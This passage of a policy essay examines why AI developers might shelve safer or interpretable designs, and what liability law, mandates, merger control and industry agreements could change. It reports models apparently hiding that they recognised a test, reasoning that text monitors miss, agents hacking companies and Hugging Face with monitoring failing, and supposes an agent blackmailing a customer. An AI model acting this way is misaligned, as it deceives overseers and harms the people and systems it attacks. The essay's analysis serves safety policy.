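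Bengio's supporters can also reply that the conversion is a choice, and that whoever runs the system can refuse requests that look like steps in an automated plan. That may work while one organization controls access, but the original argument would apply again if anyone could download the system or if a rival offered a similar one without the restriction.

### Studying ordinary models after training

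Leading developers mostly study their models after training them. This requires no change to the product and no loss of capability, so it almost entirely avoids the conflict with profit. It also works on the models people are using.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a recent example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put the model's internal numbers into words and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases where the model had apparently recognized that it was being tested but had not said so. They checked these findings by other means, because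 the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods for explaining AI can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment with a similar flaw, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard statistical methods found apparent brain activity related to social emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

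Ordinary models may be easier to interpret than researchers used to think. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes work by Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of models. Goodfire found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in certain layers made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. Most neurons seemed to have a single recognizable function. It is unclear whether this also applies to leading developers' models, whose designs are secret. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Such a purchase would not fit the usual pattern of a killer acquisition, because Goodfire is trying to understand models like OpenAI's, not replace them.

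Developers have also become less ambitious about this research. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into parts and explain completely how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going well enough that Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it uses on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

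Lindsey gives two urgent reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led them to do it. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

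Two well-funded teams have found that fully understanding a model takes too long, which suggests that the problem is hard. But both studied models that weren't designed to be understood, so their experience is weak evidence of how far a developer could get by spending the same money on an interpretable design from the start.

### Held back, or not good enough yet?

OpenAI's sparse models are a clear case of a design rejected for ordinary reasons. The company published the method, released the models and explained why the design costs too much. Scientist AI is not yet a product, so nobody could be holding it back. Concept-based models are harder to classify, because they are less far behind conventional models and almost nobody has tried to close the gap.

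Underinvestment could itself produce such a gap. Thousands of engineers have spent years learning which settings, data and chips suit ordinary transformers. A new design starts without this knowledge, so it does badly in its first tests, which gives developers a reason not to fund further ones. The replacement effect can also stop research on a design long before there is a finished product to shelve, as it may have done for a time with Gilead's second HIV drug.

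Steerling-8B shows how a developer's inexperience with a design can look like a flaw in the design itself. Guide Labs used a schedule that hid too much of the text from the model late in the main training run, and the model's general knowledge score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained too little mathematics and programming. Another 150 billion tokens of training with better settings and data raised the general knowledge score from 29.8 to 46.4 and the mathematics score from 14.0 to 44.4.

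Cost does not explain why larger companies have not tried such an experiment. Steerling-8B's main run took about 161,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $322,000, or less than three minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Staff, data and failed attempts would add a lot, but even a run 100 times larger would cost only about $32 million in computing. A developer might still decline because it expects the design to fail, or because it wants its best researchers on other work.

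The most informative evidence would come from training the two designs at increasing sizes, with the same data and equally careful tuning. If the interpretable version needed 20% more computing at every size, developers could make it competitive by paying for that extra computing, and their refusal to build it would need another explanation. If the extra computing it needed grew from 20% to 100% to 500% as size increased, the design itself would be the problem.

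It would also help to compare companies that have agents to protect, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with organizations that don't, such as universities, new firms and public laboratories, as in the study of killer acquisitions. If well-funded newcomers saw the same results and also chose ordinary transformers, cannibalization could not be the reason, although rivalry still could, because newcomers need customers too. If they made the design work on a budget an established developer could easily have afforded, underinvestment would be the better explanation. Internal documents could then show whether the developer rejected the design because of its test results or a forecast of lost sales.

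## What AI developers and their customers have chosen so far

Nobody has yet built a finished interpretable agent, so no developer has had to decide whether to sell one. But developers have often had to choose between a safer course and a more profitable one. Most of these choices were about added safeguards, such as filters and age limits, which leave the main product on sale. Developers would probably be more reluctant to adopt a new design than these choices suggest. The record is also uneven, because companies announce their sacrifices, while the safeguards they reject usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits and accidents.

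### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's handling of chatbots comes closest to cannibalization. The company earns most of its money from advertising, mainly from ads shown next to search results. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a language model that could hold a conversation, but did not offer it to the general public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two Google engineers who had wanted to release a chatbot, left that year and founded Character.AI.

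OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had to be more cautious than a start-up, because people rely on its answers and mistakes would damage its reputation. The worry was reasonable, since chatbots of the time often made things up. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less need for a page of links and advertisements. The remarks to staff are evidence of the concern about reputation, but the commercial motive is only inferred from how Google makes its money.

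Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In May 2024 it began showing AI answers above the links in US search results, where they competed directly with its main product. Some early answers were absurd, including a suggestion to put glue on pizza. The Pew Research Center later found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. Google's revenue from search advertising nevertheless rose from about $175 billion in 2023 to about $198 billion in 2024.

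Google behaved much like the firm with 100 customers in the earlier example, which held a product back until a rival was likely to sell it, but Google held back the riskier product. The replacement effect can delay dangerous products as well as safe ones, and in this case a new competitor ended a delay that may have been protecting the public.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. At least two of them died by suicide after long conversations with its chatbots, and several families sued. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then lower the limit. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Kentucky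 Attorney General noted in a complaint against the company that minors kept access to other features, such as interactive stories.

The company had already tried milder measures, including filtered characters, fewer romantic conversations and a tool for parents. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said these had driven away much of its under-18 user base and that he expected to lose more. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a reprint of a TechCrunch interview, adds that Anand accepted some teenagers might move to competitors such as OpenAI. He hoped the decision would set a standard for the industry. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters three months later, though it planned to bring back a version designed for them.

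Character.AI thus adopted a safeguard that it expected to drive customers away, despite competition from rivals. Anand gave moral reasons for the decision, but the company was also under heavy pressure. Regulators were asking questions, California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators had said the day before that they would introduce a bill to keep such chatbots from minors. A company that expects the law to bar some of its customers loses little by dropping them early, and doing so may reduce what it later has to pay in court.

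Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the limits took effect. Other developers might conclude that protecting minors ruined it, but its finances do not support that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by the company's current chief executive:

| | Millions of dollars a month |
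|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

The company's revenue in its best month was little more than half of its average monthly spending on computing in 2025. If minors had brought in a tenth of that revenue, in line with their share of users, losing all of them would have cost the company about $0.5 million a month, a small part of the loss in August 2026. The company would also have saved the cost of running their chats.

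The limits may still have contributed. Teenagers might have used the service more than adults did, and seen more advertisements. But in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the limits. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also said in court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Adults had other reasons to leave in 2026, including heavy advertising, tighter limits on free use and a new model that one user called "lobotomized", according to 404 Media. The lawsuits arose from the period before the limits, so some of the legal costs came from adopting the limits too late.

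### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The following month OpenAI explained that it had started using ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal, which had probably made the model more eager to please. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

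OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, which suggests that there were limits to what it would do to profit from flattery. But the behaviour had already become a public embarrassment, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have withdrawn the update too.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had sent an internal message in October warning of severe competitive pressure and saying that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

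Of the four reasons for rejecting a safer product, rivalry fits this case best. OpenAI worried that customers would prefer a rival's product. It had no older product to protect from GPT-5, which was meant to replace GPT-4o. Flattery also fits poorly with the view that customers will demand safety, because many of the people most exposed to its harm asked for the old model back.

### OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT text

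A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common method, a secret rule marks half of the possible words at each step as favoured, and the model chooses those words slightly more often. About 100 of 200 words written by a person would be favoured, while 200 watermarked words might include 120. A person's text would contain that many by chance less than 1% of the time. Anyone with the secret rule can check a text for the watermark, but changing the words weakens the pattern.

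OpenAI had discussed a watermark for ChatGPT's text for about two years, and had a working one for about a year, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on it in August 2024. An insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder (2024). OpenAI could release it so that teachers and others could identify ChatGPT's writing, or keep working on it while users remained hard to detect.

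OpenAI surveyed its users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark "and a rival didn't", in the wording quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. Willison concluded that with several good chatbots on the market, a watermark would put the company using it at a disadvantage and still fail to catch determined cheats, who could switch to another chatbot.

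OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). People could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. The watermark might also stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language, and even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. The company said it had put images and audio first because they posed greater risks.

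These doubts were at least partly justified. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's later test results. The detector was set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked text, or about 100 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. It caught about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, but only 17% after someone had changed a quarter of the words. OpenAI's 2024 description of the method as highly accurate, even after paraphrasing, now looks optimistic, unless the company has since changed the method.

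Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Models already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU. Customers who build on its models elsewhere can turn the watermark on (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company extended marking to text "to comply with the EU AI Act". OpenAI had been marking images since 2024 without any such obligation.

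Anthropic responded to the same law by marking Claude's text worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that the marks apply to all of the company's main products, and customers cannot turn them off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Google had already started watermarking text in its Gemini app in 2024. Its researchers compared user ratings of nearly 20 million responses and found no noticeable loss of quality from the watermark. That result is little evidence about OpenAI's problem, because the users who rated the responses were not deciding whether to use a chatbot that could identify their writing.

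OpenAI therefore seems to have waited partly because of competition and partly because of real doubt about how well the watermark worked. The same watermark is probably less costly for Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, than for a company with many student customers. In the EU, the law also requires rivals to mark their text, so the survey question's condition that they don't no longer holds there.

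### One model under two names

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. According to its November 2026 launch announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic could have sold the less restricted version to everyone or to nobody. Its choice presumably loses some sales, because the filters block some legitimate requests and engineers who are turned away may try a competitor. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the loss, but it is probably small, since most customers use Claude for programming and office work that the filters rarely affect, and sales of Mythos recover part of it. So neither cannibalization nor rivalry was much of an obstacle. The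 arrangement also protects Anthropic from lawsuits and bad publicity, so it would make sense even for a company with no special concern for safety.

### Safeguards inside the companies

Developers also use models themselves, often before anyone outside has seen them. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off, but they did not present a count of how often this happens. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan thought running models this way might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not name one.

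OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used in the public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test. A filter that makes a model refuse, for example, would hide whether the model can break into a computer. But a monitor that only watches the model does not interfere with the test in this way. OpenAI had some monitoring running, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing.

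None of the four reasons clearly explains these decisions. No customers were choosing between the guarded and unguarded versions, so neither cannibalization nor a direct loss of sales could have been the motive. Rivalry might have mattered indirectly if checking every test would have delayed the next release. The companies may also have underestimated the danger because they believed they had cut the models off from the outside world.

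### What buyers say they want

Responses to OpenAI's surveys depended heavily on who was asked and about what. In the same month that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use a watermarked version less, OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey in which people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. Most people in the worldwide survey would have benefited from detecting other people's AI writing, while the ChatGPT users were considering a tool that might detect their own. The users also had a fairer objection, as 69% of them expected the tool to lead to false accusations.

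The results come from internal documents, and OpenAI has not published the sample sizes or full questions. Users who would use the product less would also not necessarily leave. If 30% of users each cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by about 6%. That loss might be acceptable if the safeguard worked, but a company competing for daily users would notice it.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) reports a survey in which more than 1,000 people in Germany chose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. They were willing to pay more for explanations, but not for lower energy use. An explanation helps the person who reads it, while most of the benefit of lower energy use goes to other people. A safer AI design offers both kinds of benefit. Buyers might pay to understand why an agent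 made a decision about their own business, but pay little or nothing to reduce the chance of a disaster that would mostly affect others. People spend no money when they choose between imaginary products, so their choices tend to overstate what they would really pay.

Business purchases give a rougher but more realistic picture. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, summarized the reasons as low cost, good performance and easy customization. The chairs considered this a security risk, so the companies either disagreed or thought the savings were worth the risk. Character.AI also switched to adapting open-weight models to cut costs, though nothing suggests it considered safety.

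These purchases do not prove that businesses are indifferent to safety, since Mills notes that some customers regard open-weight models as the safer choice. A bank that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its data to a developer, and nobody can change or withdraw the model without the bank's consent. The bank gains control over its own risks, which is different from reducing the chance that AI systems in general will cause serious harm.

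Anthropic may have grown rapidly because businesses reward a developer known for caution, as some argue, because it had some of the best programming agents on the market, or both. Separating these explanations would require observing customers choose between equally capable agents with different safety records, and no published study has done this.

### Why customers cannot compare rare failures

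A customer can find out fairly quickly which of two agents is more capable. If one completes 80% of its tasks and the other 70%, about 300 tasks with each would usually show a statistically significant difference, and a busy company might run that many in a day.

Now suppose one agent causes a serious accident once in 100,000 tasks and the other once in 200,000. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident with the first agent and a 95% chance with the second. To tell them apart as reliably, it would need to run between four and five million tasks with each agent. That would take more than 400 years, and the developer would have replaced both agents long before then.

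Developers can pool data from all their customers, but they rarely publish comparable accident rates. Tests are an imperfect substitute, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and buyers have to trust that the developer sells the version it tested.

Customers can compare the drawbacks of safety measures more easily than the benefits. If one model refuses a harmless question that another answers, the customer notices at once and can switch. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to reduce unnecessary refusals than to reduce rare accidents.

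After a serious accident, customers may not switch to a safer developer. If one company's agent blackmailed a customer, other customers might reasonably wonder whether every agent could do the same, and put off buying any of them. A careful developer would then lose sales because of a rival's failure, and its own safety work would partly benefit its rivals. This gives developers a reason to share safety research, but it also weakens each one's reason to pay for it.

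### Profit maximizers or companies with a mission

People who study these companies disagree about what drives them. One view is that the leading developers are ordinary profit maximizers, whatever their founders intended. Training frontier models requires enormous sums from investors and computing suppliers, who expect a return. A developer that regularly gave up revenue for safety would lose funding to one that did not, and would soon lose its leading position. Supporters point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman was back within five days.

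On this view, people at an AI company can sincerely worry about safety while the company as a whole does what its funding requires. Mills quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and has since been invited back to speak to its employees, as saying that the companies have a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about their work.

Others argue that some developers do sacrifice profit. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company began to offer Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. No law required Anthropic to wait, and it gave up the chance to be first in what became a huge market. However, it was then a small company with no commercial product, and it could not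 have known how large the market would be. Holding back a model with a comparable lead today would cost far more.

Safety may also be a selling point. Businesses want agents that follow instructions and keep data private, and a developer known for this can charge more. Some people in the industry argue that the threat of lawsuits gives companies enough reason to be careful. But both arguments assume that developers are pursuing profit, in which case they would pay for safety only as long as customers, courts or regulators notice.

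The most revealing decisions are therefore those where safety requires a sacrifice and outsiders are unlikely to find out what the developer chose. The use of unguarded models inside companies is one of the few such decisions on record, and there a developer with a strong public commitment to safety did no better than its main competitor. This counts against relying on a developer's stated mission, though carelessness would explain the result just as well as greed would. The record may be unfair to developers, because cases where a company quietly made the safer choice would rarely become public.

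A developer can be motivated by both its mission and profit. In the example with 100 customers, a developer willing to give up 5% of its profit for safety would launch the safer product, but one that cared only about profit would not. A sincere mission could therefore be enough to preserve readable reasoning while the cost is modest, but probably not to make a developer adopt a design that halved its profit.

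## Laws, ownership and agreements that change the incentive

In the example with 100 customers, launching the safer product costs the developer 4% of its profit, so modest outside pressure could change its decision. Different kinds of pressure address different reasons for refusing. Making harm expensive by law won't resolve a developer's honest doubts about whether the design works, and merger control won't stop customers from preferring the riskier agent.

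### Making developers pay for harm

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, whom many legal systems hold responsible for any injuries the animal causes.

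Let h be the expected harm from each customer of the old agent, and suppose the developer has to pay for all of it. The safer product causes none. The developer's profit is then

holding back: 1,000 − 100h

launching: 960 − 40h

Launching is the better choice once 60h exceeds 40, so h must exceed about 0.67, or roughly 7% of the margin on each customer. Liability is therefore effective against cannibalization when the decision is close. Rivalry is harder to overcome, because customers who want the more capable agent will keep buying it until liability raises its price enough to change their minds.

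The developer may also pay for only part of the harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built an agent and the customer who instructed it. If the harm is 1 per customer and the customer bears half, the developer counts only 0.5 and withholds the safer product.

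Harms too large for a company to pay for weaken the incentive further. Suppose the old agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 100,000. The expected cost is 100 a year, or 1 per customer, which should be enough to make the company launch the safer design. But a company worth 10,000 can pay no more than that, so its expected bill is only 10 a year, or 0.1 per customer, and it doesn't launch. The company would have to be worth about 66,700, two-thirds of the damage, for the expected bill to change its decision.

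In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in which courts would add punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents, to account for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. In the example, the unpayable part of the disaster has an expected cost of 90 a year. If smaller accidents of the same kind happen once every ten years, a court could add 900 to each award, which the company can afford. This works only if minor accidents give warning of major ones, and a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Compulsory insurance would also help, up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

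### What a victim would have to prove

In most US claims about a dangerous design, the injured person has to show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a "reasonable alternative design" at a reasonable cost, and that not doing so left the product unreasonably dangerous. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a table saw without a flesh-detecting brake. An appeal court upheld the award, but saw manufacturers still did not generally adopt the brake.

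Under this test, a developer that gave up readable reasoning to save a little computing might lose a case over harm its agent caused. OpenAI's sparse models would not help the victim, because a design that needs at least 100 times as much computing is hardly a reasonable alternative. The test also discourages a developer from building an interpretable agent and showing that it works, because that would be evidence against its existing agent. Liggett had the same fear about its palladium cigarette.

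Strict liability without proof of a defect avoids the problem, since the developer pays whether or not anyone knows of a better design. It also gives the developer a reason to look for one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model law of this kind, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The law would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

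The institute itself describes these harms as larger than any insurer can absorb, and liability is weakest for harms that large. But the harms range widely in size. At its October 2026 run rate, Anthropic took in $1 billion in less than five days, so it could pay for a disaster at the bottom of the range, though not for a pandemic.

Congress had several narrower proposals before it. Senator Hawley's office announced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The act would base liability partly on whether there was a reasonable alternative design, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg describe a later Senate draft that would drop the alternative-design requirement for the worst designs. After the hacking incidents of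 summer 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI agents that break into computers, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Must the victim show a better design? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, failure to warn and some other faults | Often, though the bill allows other grounds |
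| Later Senate draft | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty | Not if the design is "manifestly unreasonable" |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Hacking by an agent after reckless design | No, but the developer must have been reckless |
| Future of Life Institute's model law | Any catastrophic harm its model causes | No |

None of these had become law by early December 2026. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, which the legal experts Eastland consulted thought might be too weak. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that courts could adapt old principles to AI, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability. The EU has gone further with its revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.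 The directive counts software as a product and makes it easier for an injured person to prove a defect in a complex system.

The usual objection is that heavy liability discourages useful products as well as dangerous ones, and evidence from other industries partly supports this. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that US manufacturers facing higher liability costs spent more on developing products, but those facing very high costs spent less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that after patients with failed jaw implants sued the companies that had supplied the plastic, suppliers stopped selling to implant makers and patenting of new implants fell by roughly a third.

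An AI developer is in a similar position to the plastics suppliers, because other companies build products on its models. It might stop selling to hospitals or banks, or, as Kahn suggests, start competing with its customers to control how they use the model. A high threshold for harm partly answers the objection, because ordinary customers would rarely come near it. Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because the Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after a release they cannot recall.

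### Requiring safety before anyone is hurt

A mandate applies to every seller at once, so customers can't leave for a rival that has kept the old design. The developer that would lose its whole $100 a month per customer by switching alone would keep $70 if every seller had to switch.

A mandate can require a particular design or a result. US rules on child-resistant packaging, which covered most prescription drugs from 1974, required a result, so manufacturers could use any cap that passed the test. Under the original test, at least 85% of a panel of young children had to fail to open a package within five minutes, and at least 80% had to fail even after watching someone open it. At least 90% of adults had to be able to open it.

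Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut young children's deaths from prescription drugs by about 45%, or some 460 deaths by 1992. He allowed for the long-term fall in such deaths, which had other causes too. Viscusi had earlier found no clear benefit for aspirin and suggested that parents became careless or left hard-to-open caps off. The two studies covered different products and used different methods, so both may be partly right, but Rodgers had many more years of data.

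The packaging rule worked partly because a panel could test a cap in minutes. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI agent will cause a disaster, so some people would rather regulate design. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, recommended at the Senate hearing that Congress require developers to preserve agents' chains of thought. Depending on the wording, a developer might satisfy such a rule by storing whatever text its agent wrote. To keep the reasoning useful, the rule would also have to limit opaque reasoning or require a minimum level of monitorability.

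The main AI safety laws mostly regulate how developers manage risk:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Does it reach design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Only if the developer's own framework does |
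| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Indirectly, through the duty to reduce risk |

California's law could still strengthen a voluntary promise about design. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would keep its models' reasoning readable, breaking that promise could bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the developer could openly drop the promise by changing the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

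New York's legislature had originally passed a stronger rule, which banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced the ban with duties closer to California's. The ban might have made developers compare designs, because it is harder to call a risk reasonable when a cheap design change would remove it.

The EU has the most power over design. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk and can restrict or recall a model. A voluntary code that helps developers comply includes ways to make a model's chain of thought transparent in its list of possible safeguards. But the code doesn't require any particular architecture, and the Commission has held its enforcement powers for only four months.

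In September 2026, US senators were discussing a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) touches on how developers build their systems, because the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in some emergencies. But for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, a kill switch is closer to an added safeguard than to a safer design.

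Opponents of design rules argue that legislators would freeze a technology that changes every few months. A rule written in 2023 might have required filters that were obsolete by 2026. An expiry date would reduce this risk. A law could, for example, require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable for three years, unless they showed regulators an equally effective way to monitor the models.

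### Keeping a challenger on the market

Competition policy mainly addresses cannibalization. If a competition authority stopped the developer with 100 customers from buying and closing a rival, the developer would have to match the rival's safer product or lose 60 customers.

The evidence on drug companies suggests that an authority could focus on AI developers that buy a start-up with a competing design. The authority could allow the purchase on condition that the buyer keeps developing the design or licenses it to someone who will.

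In AI, however, a buyer may be able to get a company's staff and technology without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, and paid to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, rehiring the start-up's two founders. Unlike a large acquisition, hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence usually does not require notifying US authorities. If a small firm lost the 20 people who understood its unusual design, the effect could be the same as closing the firm.

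Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then approved it because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. The European Commission dropped its inquiry after a court ruling in another case limited its powers. Authorities can treat mass hiring as a merger where the law is broad enough, but they have not yet stopped such a deal in AI.

Founders object that tighter review would make start-ups harder to sell, so investors would put less money into new ones. Some investors would, but an AI start-up could still sell to a company without a competing product, or to one that agreed to continue work on the design. Engineers must also remain free to change jobs, so any review of hiring should cover only deals in which a company pays for most of a rival's team at once.

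Compulsory licensing goes further by making an incumbent share its inventions. The best-studied case is the 1956 settlement between AT&T and the US government, which required the Bell companies to license all their existing patents, nearly 8,000, to almost any US company for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared later patents that built on Bell's with patents that built on similar ones from other companies. In an early version of the study, they found that licensing increased follow-on inventions by about 17%. Small and young companies accounted for much of the increase.

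Licensing Bell's patents helped competitors only outside telecommunications, where AT&T could not also keep them away from buyers. Makers of computers and other electronic goods could use the transistor patents freely. A company could also use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but until 1968 AT&T banned customers from attaching it to the network.

Patents matter less for AI. If a developer had shelved a safer design, a competitor would need money for computing to build it, as well as the developer's training methods and the results of its failed experiments, which companies keep secret. An order to share this information would be much more intrusive than an order to license patents. It would also expose technology that might be dangerous in other hands, and companies might do less research if they expected to have to share the results. Such an order would make most sense for a company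 that had developed a safer design and decided not to use it, since the company would lose little by sharing it.

### Agreements to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to extend the agreement to countries such as China.

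The heads of rival companies responded quickly, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called them "morally binding", so presumably no court would enforce them. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed writing evaluators, audits and speed limits into law.

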